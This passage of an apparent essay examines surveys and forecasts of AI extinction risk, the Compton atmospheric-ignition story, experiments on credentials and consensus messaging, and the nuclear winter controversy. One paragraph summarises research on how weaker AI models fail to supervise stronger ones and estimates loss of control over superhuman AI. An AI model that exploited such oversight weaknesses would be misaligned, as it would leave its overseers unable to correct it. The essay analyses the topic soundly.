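People who knew these ideas were more worried. Of those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that much scepticism comes from not having read the arguments. The pattern could also arise because worried people look for the arguments. His own experiment gives his explanation little support, since participants' opinions barely moved after they read one of four short articles, three of them warnings. Most of the safety researchers in his sample came from the fellowship programme that funded the study.

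His results make it hard to rely on the survey numbers as evidence for or against the danger. A researcher who has never heard the main argument for a danger is a poor authority on its probability, whether they put it at 10% or zero.

### What newer surveys ask

A larger survey, *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), asked 4,260 researchers to name their biggest worry about AI, rather than to estimate probabilities. Only 3% named existential risk. Malicious use came first with 11%, followed by misuse, misinformation and the effect on jobs, and another 4% named alignment and control. 87% said AI's benefits were at least as large as its risks.

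The two surveys asked different questions, and their results are compatible. O'Donovan and colleagues present the 3% as a corrective to talk of extinction, but a researcher can believe that AI has a 5% chance of destroying humanity and still worry more about fake news, which is already here. The answers behind the 3% also date from the summer of 2024, and AI has changed a lot since then.

The two teams have criticised each other's methods. O'Donovan and colleagues say that asking researchers for probabilities treats them as if they had privileged knowledge of the future. Grace replies that the rival survey had a response rate of only 4%, against 15% for hers, while O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6%. The rates differ mostly because they count different groups. O'Donovan and colleagues invited 99,516 people, of whom 7,595 (7.6%) started the survey and 5,318 (about 5%) finished it, and they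 analysed 4,260 responses (4%). Grace's 15% includes everyone who answered any question, and 14% reached her last one. The fair comparison is between the shares who reached the end, 14% for Grace's survey and about 5% for the other.

Who is surveyed matters even more than the response rate. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports answers to nearly the same extinction question from the audience at a Harvard event on the subject. Before the event, the median answer was between 40% and 60%, about ten times what AI researchers had said in 2023. People who attend such an event are presumably more worried about extinction than most.

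The newest figures come from a standing panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually good records at predicting world events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the panel's answers from May and June 2026. Panel members estimated the chance that, by 2100, AI causes a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's people within a five-year period. The median expert put it at 2% if progress is slow and AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and at 10% if progress is rapid and AI can by then match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical work.

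This design is better because by 2030 everyone will be able to see which condition the world is closer to. The panel also forecast smaller disasters, and the median expert saw a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. Assuming such an event happens, the experts gave a 50% chance of it happening by 2035 and a 25% chance by 2031. Forecasters can build a track record with predictions like these, which they can never do with predictions of extinction.

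### An aircraft, a reactor and an opinion

The aeroplane comparison is persuasive because people trust aircraft engineers' numbers. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa objected to the *New York Times* essay, writing that flight safety rests on well-understood physics and data while the AI estimates are "just made-up numbers". He is right about the difference. The reactor estimates of the 1970s fall somewhere between the two in how well grounded they are.

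| | Airliner | Reactor | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The number | Under one failure of a kind that destroys the aircraft per billion flight hours | One core melt per 20,000 reactor-years (1975 estimate) | Median of 5% or 10% for extinction or similar |
| What it rests on | Tests, and long service by similar aircraft | Failure rates of parts, combined by calculation | Researchers' judgement |
| How an error would show | Investigators would see too many crashes within a few years | A few melts over several decades | A survivor of a catastrophe short of extinction might notice |

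Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, use a similar division in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability from past cases, as a car insurer does, or from a reliable theory of how the event comes about. Astronomers combine the two for asteroids, using physics and records of thousands of small impacts to work out how often a huge one should happen, though nobody has ever seen one. AI extinction has no past cases and no such theory, so forecasters have only personal judgement.

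Such estimates can change greatly depending on how the question is asked. Grace discusses an experiment in which researchers first gave people examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and then asked for the chance of extinction in the form "1 in X". The answers were nearly a million times lower than usual. She points out that nobody seems to have repeated the result, and that people who mean one in a million would more naturally write 0% or 1% than 5%. This is a fair defence of the 5%, but the number of crashes in an airline's records doesn't depend on how a question is worded.

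The comparison correctly reflects how little risk of this kind people tolerate. The aviation target allows a given fatal failure about once in 100 million ten-hour flights, and a 10% chance of a crash is ten million times higher. Even if the researchers' 10% were a hundred times too high, a 0.1% chance would still be intolerable, because airlines that lost one flight in a thousand would have about 30,000 crashes a year.

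The comparison implies that the 10% is an engineer's finding. If half of an aircraft's designers put its chance of crashing at 10% and a quarter put it at zero, the airline would check their calculations and find that at least one group had made a mistake. AI researchers disagree this much because they have no shared calculation to check. Axios partly acknowledges this when it says that inside a laboratory 10% can be "shorthand for enormous uncertainty".

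A sensible passenger might still refuse to board. An engineer who says "I can't calculate the risk, but I'm worried and we have no plan" has given a good reason to delay the flight. Hubinger said something close to this, and the comparison would have been more honest without the percentage.

### Compton's three in a million

Some people who want AI companies to calculate the risk of catastrophe cite a precedent from the Manhattan Project. In 1942 physicists on the project considered whether an atomic bomb could set fire to the atmosphere. The heat might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, and the energy released might fuse more of them until the whole atmosphere had burned. Robert Oppenheimer took the problem to Arthur Compton, who ran the project's Chicago laboratory.

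The number came much later, in 1959, when the novelist Pearl Buck interviewed Compton for *The American Weekly*, a Sunday magazine, under the headline "The bomb—the end of the world?" According to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, she wrote that Compton would let the project go ahead only if the chance of igniting the air and sea was below three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. Horgan, in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, gives the odds as one in three million, which is nine times smaller. Few people seem to have noticed the discrepancy, which suggests that nobody was using the figure for anything that depended on its size.

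There are good reasons to doubt that anyone ever calculated the odds. In his memoir, published three years earlier, Compton wrote that he had demanded a "firm and reliable conclusion" that the bomb could not ignite the air or the sea, and he gave no odds. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reports that Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical physicists at Los Alamos, said the calculations had shown ignition to be "incredibly impossible". Bethe told the journalist John Horgan that before the first test he was completely certain the atmosphere would not burn, and was worried only about a part of the bomb he had helped design. In a later version of the interview, Horgan writes that Compton "allegedly" gave Buck the odds.

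The surviving Los Alamos calculation does not contain a probability either. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller wrote it up in 1946, a year after the test, as *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*. They found that the hot air would always lose more energy as radiation than the burning nitrogen would release, so the fire would go out. This gives a safety margin. If the calculation is correct, the chance of disaster is practically zero, and any real risk comes from the physicists having made a mistake or overlooked something.

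The three-in-a-million figure would therefore have to be roughly the rate at which physicists get such calculations wrong, which they had no way of knowing. Konopinski and his colleagues were more modest and ended by recommending further work, because the argument was complicated and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. In 1954, Los Alamos physicists expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test to release about 6 megatons. It released 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would hardly react.

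In 2025 the MIT physicist Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, proposed that AI companies calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that people will lose control of a superhuman AI. He put it at about 90%. In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, he and three students had measured how well weaker AI models supervise stronger ones in games such as debating and finding hidden flaws in code. They rated the models on the scale used for chess players, where someone 400 points ahead of an opponent would win about ten points for every one lost. With the stronger model ahead by that much, they estimated that supervision would succeed 52% of the time in debates and 10% of the time with the code.

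These numbers are better than a survey because anybody can rerun the games and might get a different answer. But Tegmark's 90% still depends heavily on a judgement about how much a game about code resembles keeping control of a superhuman AI. Naming the result after Compton makes it sound like a standard that the Manhattan Project had already met. As far as the evidence shows, the project never had such a number, and its physicists went ahead because they thought they had shown that the disaster was impossible, which nobody has shown about AI.

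### Can governments use these numbers?

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should ignore estimates of AI extinction risk. They argue that a government that restricts what people may do owes them reasons, and that "an expert guessed 10%" isn't one. In a forecasting tournament in 2022, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. The participants had spent months trying to persuade one another, and few changed their minds.

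A good track record is weak evidence that a forecaster can judge the probability of rare events, as Narayanan and Kapoor show with two imaginary forecasters. One always knows the true probability of every event. The other does too, but never gives a figure below 1%, and so says 1% when the truth is one in a million. The second forecaster exaggerates some dangers ten-thousandfold, yet almost all their scores are identical. Telling them apart with confidence would take about a hundred million forecasts with one common scoring method and about a trillion with another.

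Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who think AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who fear extinction are more likely to forecast it. These biases are plausible. Narayanan and Kapoor set aside the reasons why forecasters might guess too low, arguing that people who want to restrict others' freedom have the burden of proof.

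Numbers don't always make opinions clearer. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as an optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would not call anyone an optimist about technology unless their estimate was about a thousand times lower.

Grace replies that governments can't avoid guessing. A decision to leave AI companies alone also relies on a guess about how dangerous their products are, and the guesses of thousands of researchers are often better than the unstated guess of whoever makes the decision. She adds that people used to claim nobody working in AI was worried about extinction, and that the surveys disproved this whether or not their estimates of the risk are accurate.

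She is right that there is no neutral choice, and Narayanan and Kapoor make guesses of their own. They write that restricting AI development is likely to increase the risk of extinction, which is a claim about the same probability they say nobody can estimate. But they respond to the uncertainty sensibly, by preferring policies that would do some good whether the risk is large or negligible.

A rough calculation shows the limits of that rule. Suppose a safety measure would remove a tenth of the risk of a catastrophe that kills 800 million people, a tenth of the world's population, and a government is willing to spend $10 million to prevent one death. If the measure costs $10 billion, it is worth paying for as long as the chance of the catastrophe is above about 1 in 80,000. Every median in the recent surveys is far higher than that, so the experts' disagreements don't affect the decision.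 If the measure is a long halt to AI development that costs the world $20 trillion, the chance has to be above 2.5%. The 2026 panel's figures fall on both sides of that threshold, at 2% for slow progress and 10% for rapid progress.

Narayanan and Kapoor would object that such arithmetic can justify almost any measure, because even a tiny probability of 800 million deaths outweighs the measure's drawbacks. The objection has some force. Someone could run the same calculation for an alien invasion, and the result would depend just as much on the assumption that the measure works. For the halt, that assumption is at least as uncertain as the 10%, since a halt in one country might only let another take the lead.

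## Whether credentials and comparisons persuade the public

When Raskin made the aeroplane comparison on television, the presenter said he would stay at the gate. Neither his reaction nor the amount of news coverage shows how the comparison affects the public. To find out, researchers have to give different versions of a message to people chosen at random and compare their answers. Most of the good experiments of this kind are about climate change, because campaigners have spent years telling the public what climate scientists think.

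### One professor with two opinions

Dan Kahan, a Yale law professor who studies how people judge risks, published the best-known experiment on credentials with Hank Jenkins-Smith and Donald Braman in 2011. They asked 1,500 American adults to help a friend decide whether to trust a book's author. The researchers invented three authors, all described as members of the National Academy of Sciences. One was an MIT professor who wrote about climate change, another taught at Berkeley and wrote about nuclear waste, and the third wrote about carrying concealed guns.

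The researchers showed every participant the same credentials for each author but varied the author's opinion. Some participants read that the MIT professor considered climate change an established danger, and others read that he thought the evidence was unsettled. Participants then said whether he was a trustworthy and knowledgeable expert.

The answers depended heavily on participants' values, which the researchers had measured with a questionnaire. When the professor warned about climate change, people with individualistic values were over 70 percentage points less likely than people with egalitarian values to call him an expert. When he said the evidence was unsettled, egalitarians were over 50 points less likely than individualists to call him one. The gaps were smaller for nuclear waste, at roughly 20 to 30 points, but again each side doubted the professor who disagreed with it. So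 people discounted reassurance from an eminent scientist as well as warnings.

Kahan explains this as people protecting their place among friends and neighbours. A rancher who disagrees with the neighbours about climate change may lose friends, but being wrong about it does the rancher almost no harm, since one person's opinion doesn't affect the climate. People therefore more readily accept someone as an expert if that person agrees with their group.

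A less damning explanation is also possible, since people who respect credentials equally and reason correctly can still disagree about whether an expert is reliable. Suppose two listeners both think that 80% of professors at famous universities are reliable, meaning that they answer yes-or-no questions in their field correctly 90% of the time, and that the rest are right half the time. One listener is 90% sure that climate change is dangerous, and the other is 90% sure that it isn't. If a professor says it is dangerous, the first listener should become about 87% sure that the professor is reliable, while the second should drop to about 59%.

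Kahan's result fits both explanations, and both may be true. Someone who became 90% sure by ignoring experts is still biased, even if all their later reasoning is logical. Either way, credentials do little to settle a question on which people have already taken sides. They are probably more persuasive when listeners have no opinion yet.

The experiment also included no author without credentials, so it can't show how much difference MIT's name made. An author with no degree might have done worse with everybody.

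### Ninety-seven per cent of scientists

Kahan's participants heard from one professor at a time, whereas climate campaigners prefer to use a consensus message (a statement that a given share of experts agree on a claim). Their standard message is that 97% of climate scientists have concluded that human-caused climate change is happening. Kahan expected this approach to backfire among conservative ideologues, according to Mother Jones' *How to Convince a Republican* (2014).

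In 2014 Sander van der Linden and colleagues tested several ways of telling people that climate scientists agree about climate change. They divided 1,104 people into eleven groups. One group read a plain sentence, one saw a pie chart, eight read metaphors, and one got no message. Participants estimated the share of climate scientists who agreed, both before and after.

The plain sentence raised the estimates by 17.88 percentage points and the pie chart by 14.38. The metaphors were about equally effective, but less so than the sentence or the chart. One was a question about whether parents would believe 97% of doctors who had concluded that their child was sick, followed by the fact about climate scientists. Another was a similar comparison with engineers. The simpler messages had a particularly large advantage among Republicans, according to a summary from the University of Florida.

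This result is evidence against the idea that mentioning engineers makes a warning more convincing, but van der Linden's team measured whether people had absorbed a number. Someone who has just read "97% of climate scientists" can repeat the figure when asked to estimate a percentage, and a comparison with a sick child may only distract from it. Harari and colleagues wanted their aeroplane comparison to make readers feel that a 10% chance of disaster was intolerable, which the experiment didn't test.

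Each group also had only about 100 people, so the difference between the sentence and the pie chart could easily be due to chance. Mother Jones emphasized the finding that Republicans responded best to the chart, but only a few dozen of the people who saw it could have been Republicans.

Campaigners kept using comparisons anyway. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Proven Principles of Effective Climate Change Communication* quotes a script about dentists who say a tooth can't be saved and engineers who say a house is unstable. In the script's next example, 97% of airline workers "told you not to get on a plane". The academy reports that people who watched or read the script became more convinced that humans are warming the planet and gave the issue a higher priority.

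*The Experience of Consensus*, by Goldberg, van der Linden and colleagues, is the source of the academy's claim. The experiment compared a video with a transcript containing the same information, and the video raised people's estimates of scientific agreement more. This supports putting a speaker on screen, but it doesn't show whether the comparison with dentists, engineers and airline workers persuaded people. Testing that would also require a version without the comparison.

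### From agreement to belief

Goldberg and colleagues found only indirect effects on people's own beliefs and worry. They work with a "gateway" theory, in which people who learn that scientists agree become surer that climate change is real and worry about it more, which leads them to support action.

Researchers often test the theory with a statistical model that links these steps. Suppose a message raises people's estimate of agreement by 10 points, and people whose estimates are 10 points higher tend to score 3 points higher on worry. The model's estimate of the message's effect on worry will then be 3 points. But perhaps worried people read more about the science and so give higher estimates, in which case correcting someone's estimate won't make them worry. Researchers can check this by comparing the worry of people who saw the message with that of people who didn't.

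In *The “Gateway Belief” illusion* (2017), Kahan made this comparison for a 2015 study by van der Linden's group. He reported that people who had seen the message did not differ significantly from the control group in their beliefs about climate change or their support for action. His test was the right one, although he had a stake in the answer because he had doubted consensus messages from the start.

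A much larger experiment has since found only tiny effects on belief. Većkalov and colleagues (2024) recruited 10,527 people for *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*. About a third read the 97% message, a third read an extended version, and the rest read a control message. The table gives the effects of the 97% message in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. The last column converts each effect into the share of the control group that the average reader of the message would outscore.

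| What the researchers measured | Effect | Share outscored |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate of scientific agreement | 0.47 | 68% |
| Belief that humans are the main cause | 0.10 | 54% |
| Belief that climate change is happening | 0.06 | 52% |
| Worry | 0.05 | 52% |
| Support for public action | 0.02 | 51% |

A message with no effect would give 50%. The last two effects are small enough that the true effects could be zero, and for support the researchers found weak evidence that there was no effect. The message therefore greatly changed what people thought scientists believed, but it had much less effect on what they believed themselves. It had little or no effect on what they wanted governments to do, which is usually what people who warn of a catastrophe care about most.

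The extended version added that 88% of climate experts considered climate change a crisis, and it worked no better. One reason may be that people already knew this, since their average guess was 84%. Većkalov and colleagues also suggest that 88% agreement may not be high enough to persuade people. If so, this is a serious problem for the AI debate, because AI researchers are nowhere near 88% agreement on the danger of extinction, and a median estimate of 5% is hard to turn into a consensus message.

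The participants were not typical of their countries. Two-thirds had a university degree and four-fifths lived in cities. The national samples ranged from 9 people in Lebanon to 634 in Germany. Participants started with an average estimate of 85% agreement, which left little room for improvement. A less educated public might learn more from the message. The researchers argue that even a small effect is useful because the message is short and can reach millions of people, but they found that it had less effect on people who already knew it.

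### Why the results differ

In the 27 countries, conservatives neither rejected the 97% message nor moved away from it, although Kahan's experiment suggests they would do one or the other. People on the right, and people with little trust in climate scientists, corrected their estimates more than others, mainly because they started with lower ones. Among people with the same starting estimate, those on the left moved further. Kahan would expect this kind of difference, but it is far smaller than the gaps in his experiment.

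The two experiments got different results mainly because they asked different questions. Kahan asked whether one professor was an expert, while Većkalov and colleagues asked how many scientists agreed. A conservative can accept that 97% of scientists agree and still think they are wrong.

*Learning from and about scientists* (Orchinik, Dubey and colleagues, 2024) examines what people infer about scientists who agree. The survey asked 2,545 Americans to imagine that 50%, 75%, 90%, 97% or 99% of climate scientists accepted human-caused climate change. In the control group of 847, each extra percentage point of agreement raised people's own belief by about a quarter of a point, so going from 50% to 99% would add about 12 points. Republicans and Democrats started with very different beliefs but moved by similar amounts.

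As agreement among the scientists rose, participants thought those in the majority were more skilled but also more biased. This is sensible, because scientists might all agree either because they have found the truth or because their field punishes dissent, and a listener who sees only the agreement can't tell which. About a quarter of participants believed in climate change less at 99% agreement than at 50%.

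Orchinik and colleagues also report that 54% of participants lowered their belief when agreement went from 97% to 99%. This is weak evidence of a widespread backfire. A two-point increase in agreement should raise belief by only about half a point on a 100-point scale, on average, so if people's answers vary a little at random, close to half of them will go down anyway.

The researchers then tried to improve the scientists' reputation by having some participants read a paragraph about the long history of climate science and others read one about how scientific institutions limit bias. The history paragraph raised belief by about 2.4 points. The institutions paragraph made scientists seem slightly more skilled but hardly changed how biased they seemed, and the researchers could not be confident that it raised belief. The difference between the two effects is too small to show that the history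 paragraph works better. Still, the result should worry any organisation that responds to distrust by describing its review procedures.

The participants in this experiment answered for several hypothetical levels of agreement in a row, which may have encouraged them to change their answers each time. Someone who hears a single figure on the news might not react at all.

### Generals and Republicans

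Other researchers have kept the message the same and changed the speaker. In *The Impact of Message Source on the Effectiveness of Communications*, Bolsen, Palm and Kingsland gave 1,850 people an appeal that presented climate change as a threat either to the environment or to American national security. They attributed it to military leaders, Republican leaders, Democratic leaders or climate scientists. Every speaker recommended energy efficiency and renewable energy. Some participants saw no source, according to The Conversation's *Climate scientists may not be the best communicators of climate threats*.

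The researchers had expected scientists and military leaders to be most effective on their own subjects, but they highlighted military leaders and Republicans as the speakers who could strengthen the appeal. At least in this case, the most relevant expertise was not the most persuasive. A general knows whether flooding would disable a naval base but has no special knowledge of whether carbon dioxide is warming the planet.

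Another large experiment found that conservatives were more likely to express concern about climate change when members of the armed forces described it as a security problem. The experiment tested the military speakers and the security argument together, so the speakers may not account for the whole effect.

A speaker's party can also matter more than expertise. The Monkey Cage's *Pruitt's EPA denies climate science. Republicans can correct him. Will they* (2018) describes an experiment in which people read corrections of false claims about climate change. Corrections from scientists made people moderately more likely to accept that scientists agree about climate change. Corrections from Republican politicians worked best on Republicans and independents, and increased how serious they considered the problem by up to 15% more than the scientists' corrections did.

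Party loyalty could explain why Republicans agreed more with climate science when the correction came from a Republican, but not why Democrats did too. Democrats may have reasoned that a Republican who defends climate science risks angering voters and donors, and so probably means it. A statement should be more believable when making it puts the speaker at risk, and Hubinger's admission that Anthropic lacks a plan gains credibility for the same reason.

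A politician's sincerity is weak evidence about the climate. The politician has presumably taken the scientists' word for it, so a listener who finds the politician more convincing is giving more weight to a second-hand source, and the most persuasive speaker can be one who knows very little. Trusting the politician more may be reasonable for someone who suspects the scientists of bias and believes the politician was reluctant to agree with them.

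Campaigners have tried to use speakers' credentials to persuade Republicans about climate change. The Journalist's Resource describes a set of 2019 videos whose speakers included a former Republican congressman and a retired Air Force general, Ron Keys. Keys said the military cared about climate change because "we see it as a threat to our country". Each speaker drew on his or her own background, so the videos differed in their arguments as well as their speakers. A campaign like this can show whether such videos work, but not how much of the effect comes from a general's rank.

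Some of these messenger effects may be exaggerated. Bolsen and colleagues' experiment had 1,850 people and five kinds of attribution, so about 370 people would have read each one. With groups of that size, researchers have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.2 standard deviations. The 97% message changed people's beliefs by about 0.1 standard deviations or less. If changing the speaker's name has a similarly small effect, an experiment of this size would usually miss it, and would tend to overstate the effect when it did detect one. To have the same 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.1, researchers would need about 1,600 people for each speaker.

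### Experiments on AI warnings

The experiments on AI are newer and leave out the most important comparison. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, surveyed 1,063 Americans on October 20 and 21, 2025, about which messages would make them sign a petition or contact a politician. The researchers wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four messages each time.

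Messages about jobs scored highest, those about children also did well, and those about existential risk came last. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, though it ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24. The researchers also varied the style of argument. For jobs and children, describing a concrete risk worked better than appealing to consensus, the style closest to borrowed credibility.

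This method forces people to choose, so one of the six themes had to come last even if all of them were moving. The researchers asked people what would make them act, which people often misjudge, and didn't measure whether anyone's beliefs changed. They also tested topics and styles, but didn't compare an Anthropic engineer with a stranger. Two of the researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public to demand AI regulation, so they have good reason to find out what works. They may also have been looking for an alternative to talk of extinction, which they argue triggers people's defences against thinking about death.

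Trippenbach and colleagues point out that Google searches for "AI extinction" remained extremely low after the 2023 extinction statement. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when news stories appeared about suicides linked to AI. This is some evidence that eminent signatories alone do not mobilise people. But people can read and believe a warning without searching for it, and the statement's organisers mainly wanted to make the subject respectable.

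In a survey of about 10,000 people in five countries in June 2025, 42% thought that AI developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind, and 33% thought they did. An AI company's employee who says its products are safe starts at a disadvantage with people who distrust developers. An employee who says the products are dangerous may gain credibility from that distrust, much as Republicans did when they contradicted their party.

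In March 2026, Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he co-wrote that argues superhuman AI would kill everyone. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments. About 180 people attended, and 89 completed surveys both before and after the event. Kestin and Soares report those 89 people's answers in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

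The average estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people didn't change their estimate, but 29 raised it and 6 lowered it. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, 9 raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the 10 who called themselves experts, none raised their estimate and 2 lowered it.

Newcomers would change their views most if the arguments had persuaded them, since the others had already heard those arguments, but also if they were deferring to a confident speaker on a Harvard stage. The survey can't separate these explanations because nobody heard the same talk from an unknown speaker in a rented hall. It also had no control group, and people who have just heard an hour-long warning may feel they ought to report more concern. The two men who wrote up the results had also run the event.

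Researchers don't seem to have published a study that gives people the same warning about AI and changes only who it came from, which would test the question directly. For now, the best guide is research on climate communication, which suggests that a speaker's apparent motives matter at least as much as their credentials. Those findings may not apply well to AI, because Americans have argued about climate change along party lines for decades, while many people have not yet taken a side on AI. Credentials ought to help most with people who are undecided.

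### Polls before and after September 2026

Coxon's resignation in September 2026 could serve as a natural experiment, because millions of people heard a warning from someone who had just left a leading AI company. A later poll can help measure the warning's effect only if an earlier poll asked the same question of the same kind of people, because changing a few words can produce very different answers about AI.

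The best baseline is the sentence from the 2023 extinction statement, which several surveys have used word for word. In July 2023 YouGov polled 1,001 American voters on it for the AI Policy Institute, and 70% agreed. In 2024 about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates agreed. At the Harvard event in March 2026, 93% of the 89 people agreed before the talk and 96% after it, and the share who agreed strongly rose from 73% to 85%.

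These figures can't show a trend, even though the wording is identical, because one survey sampled voters, another undergraduates and the third people at a talk about extinction. All three surveys also came before Coxon's warning. Only the 2023 poll is a suitable baseline for the country as a whole, and a comparable new poll would have to sample American voters in the same way.

Suppose such a poll found that 73% now agreed. Two polls of 1,000 people can easily differ by 4 points by chance, so the increase might not be real. But we would expect about the same increase if the warning had moved the public by 0.1 standard deviations, which is how much the 97% message moved people's belief that humans cause climate change. Ordinary polls could therefore miss a real effect of that size.

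A larger change would be easier to detect but no easier to explain. More than three years separate July 2023 from Coxon's resignation, and in that time AI improved enormously and many more people used it. A poll from August 2026 would mostly solve that problem, but it wouldn't account for the publicity that followed the resignation. People who heard about Coxon's job also heard what he said, how other researchers backed him and how the Pentagon dismissed him. No comparable group heard the same words from somebody who had never worked at Anthropic, so a poll can't show how much his former employer's name contributed.

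Agreement with the sentence is also a weak measure of concern, because people can agree without weighing AI against other problems. In Trippenbach and colleagues' five-country survey, respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment.

An experiment could isolate the effect of a credential, which polls can't do. Researchers could show people one paragraph of Coxon's warning, attributed at random to a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic, one who still worked there, a university professor or nobody. They would need about 6,400 people, or 1,600 per group, which is fewer than Većkalov and colleagues recruited. They would also have to find people who had not already heard the warning, which has become much harder since September 2026.

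## When the borrowing damages the warning or the institution

A well-known name can reduce support for a warning as well as increase it. People may stop believing the claim, stop trusting the speaker, or lose some trust in the institution whose name was borrowed. Any of these can happen without the others. For example, when the Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its support for the summary of the Reactor Safety Study, it weakened belief in Rasmussen's risk figure but probably protected its own reputation.

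### Nuclear winter

In 1982 the atmospheric chemists Paul Crutzen and John Birks pointed out that the fires after a nuclear war would make enough smoke to darken much of the Northern Hemisphere. Five American scientists, three of them at a NASA research centre in California, then estimated the cooling in *Nuclear winter* (Turco, Toon and colleagues, 1983). They calculated that in many scenarios for a war of several thousand megatons, smoke and dust would circle the Earth within two weeks, sunlight could fall to a few per cent of normal, and land temperatures could fall to between −15 and −25 °C. The fifth author was Carl Sagan, whose television series *Cosmos* had made him the best-known astronomer in the United States.

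Sagan announced the result on October 30, 1983, in *Parade*, which millions of Americans got with their Sunday newspapers. A conference in Washington opened the next day. The journal *Science* did not publish the study until December 23, although about a hundred colleagues had reviewed the findings at a closed meeting in April. Reason's *Nuclear Winter* (1985), a critical account of the launch, quotes a publicist who thought the American invasion of Grenada had helped publicize the result. The government had restricted coverage of the invasion, so reporters came home short of news and "had to come back and write about something else".

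The study was more careful than the publicity. Turco and colleagues called their results "necessarily imprecise". They had modelled a single column of air above land, with no oceans or winds. Because winds carry heat stored in the oceans over the continents, they cautioned that the real cooling might be about 30% smaller in the middle of a continent and 70% smaller on the coast. In *Parade*, Sagan wrote that land temperatures would drop to −25 °C everywhere except in narrow coastal strips.

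In a *Foreign Affairs* essay, Sagan (1983) also used the study to argue that governments should cut their arsenals until no war could cause such a catastrophe, which meant keeping only "a small percentage" of their strategic weapons. This argument further assumed that the climate would be safe below some number of warheads.

Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider, of the National Center for Atmospheric Research in Colorado, published the milder estimates in 1986, also in *Foreign Affairs*. Their three-dimensional model included oceans, winds and rain that washed out some of the smoke, and they reported that the result would be more like autumn than winter. The original five later lowered their estimates too. *Climate and Smoke* (Turco, Toon and colleagues, 1990) put the average midsummer cooling in northern middle latitudes at 10 to 20 °C, with drops of up to 35 °C in some places.

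The revision was large, but the 1983 study had nearly allowed for it. Its model started from an average temperature of about 13 °C, so a fall to between −15 and −25 °C meant a cooling of 28 to 38 °C. The study's own corrections reduce that to 20 to 27 °C inland and 8 to 11 °C on the coast. A reader who took those corrections seriously would have expected roughly the revised average cooling of 10 to 20 °C, which would still ruin a year's harvest across most of Europe and North America.

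Sagan's policy was weakened more than his science, because if the cooling was patchy and depended on which cities burned and in what season, there was no clear number of warheads below which the world was safe. The Pentagon had already used the same research to support a different policy. In a 1985 report to Congress, it accepted that nuclear winter was possible and argued that this made deterrence and missile defence more important.

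### The publicity or the numbers

Critics attacked the campaign before anyone revised the numbers. Edward Teller called Sagan a propagandist, and *Reason* published its account of the launch in May 1985, a year before Thompson and Schneider's article. The revision then gave the critics much better material. In autumn 1986 the writer Russell Seitz argued in *The National Interest* that the milder estimates showed the whole episode to be politics presented as science.

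The damage fell unevenly on the people who had made the claim. Richard Turco, the study's first author, won a MacArthur fellowship in 1986, and Crutzen won a Nobel Prize in 1995 for his work on ozone. Sagan, who had done most of the talking, took most of the abuse, and in 1992 the members of the National Academy of Sciences refused to elect him. If the harm had come only from the study's numbers, Turco should have suffered at least as much. But the launch was not the only difference between the two men, because Sagan was also a celebrity, and some scientists had looked down on him for that since before 1983.

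The new estimates would rightly have reduced belief in a deep freeze no matter who had announced the original prediction. The publicity did separate damage because it led people to remember the figure of −25 °C without its caveat, which made an ordinary correction look like a retreat. The publicity also had benefits. Ronald Reagan spoke about nuclear winter in a 1985 interview, and Mikhail Gorbachev later said the research had influenced him. A quieter launch might have protected Sagan's reputation, but it might not have reached either leader.

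Sagan lost some credibility for a better reason in 1991. When Iraqi troops threatened to burn Kuwait's oil wells, he warned that the smoke might rise high enough to disrupt farming in much of South Asia. The troops set fire to more than 600 wells. The smoke darkened the Persian Gulf and cooled it by several degrees, but little rose high enough to spread, and Asia's harvests did not suffer. Sagan later listed this forecast among his mistakes. It was a fair reason to trust his next forecast less, but it is weak evidence about nuclear winter because scattered oil fires do not behave like a burning city.

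### What later research found

Results from climate models have since moved back towards the original warning. In 2007 Alan Robock of Rutgers University and two colleagues used a modern climate model and found that smoke from a full-scale war would cool large parts of North America by more than 20 °C and parts of Eurasia by more than 30 °C. Schiff, in *Nuclear Winter Update*, describes a 2019 study by Joshua Coupe and others as a replay of the 1983 work with current arsenals and better models. Schiff also cites satellite observations of smoke from the 2017 Canadian forest fires rising far into the stratosphere. Sunlight heats soot and makes it rise, and once it is above the rain it can stay there for years.

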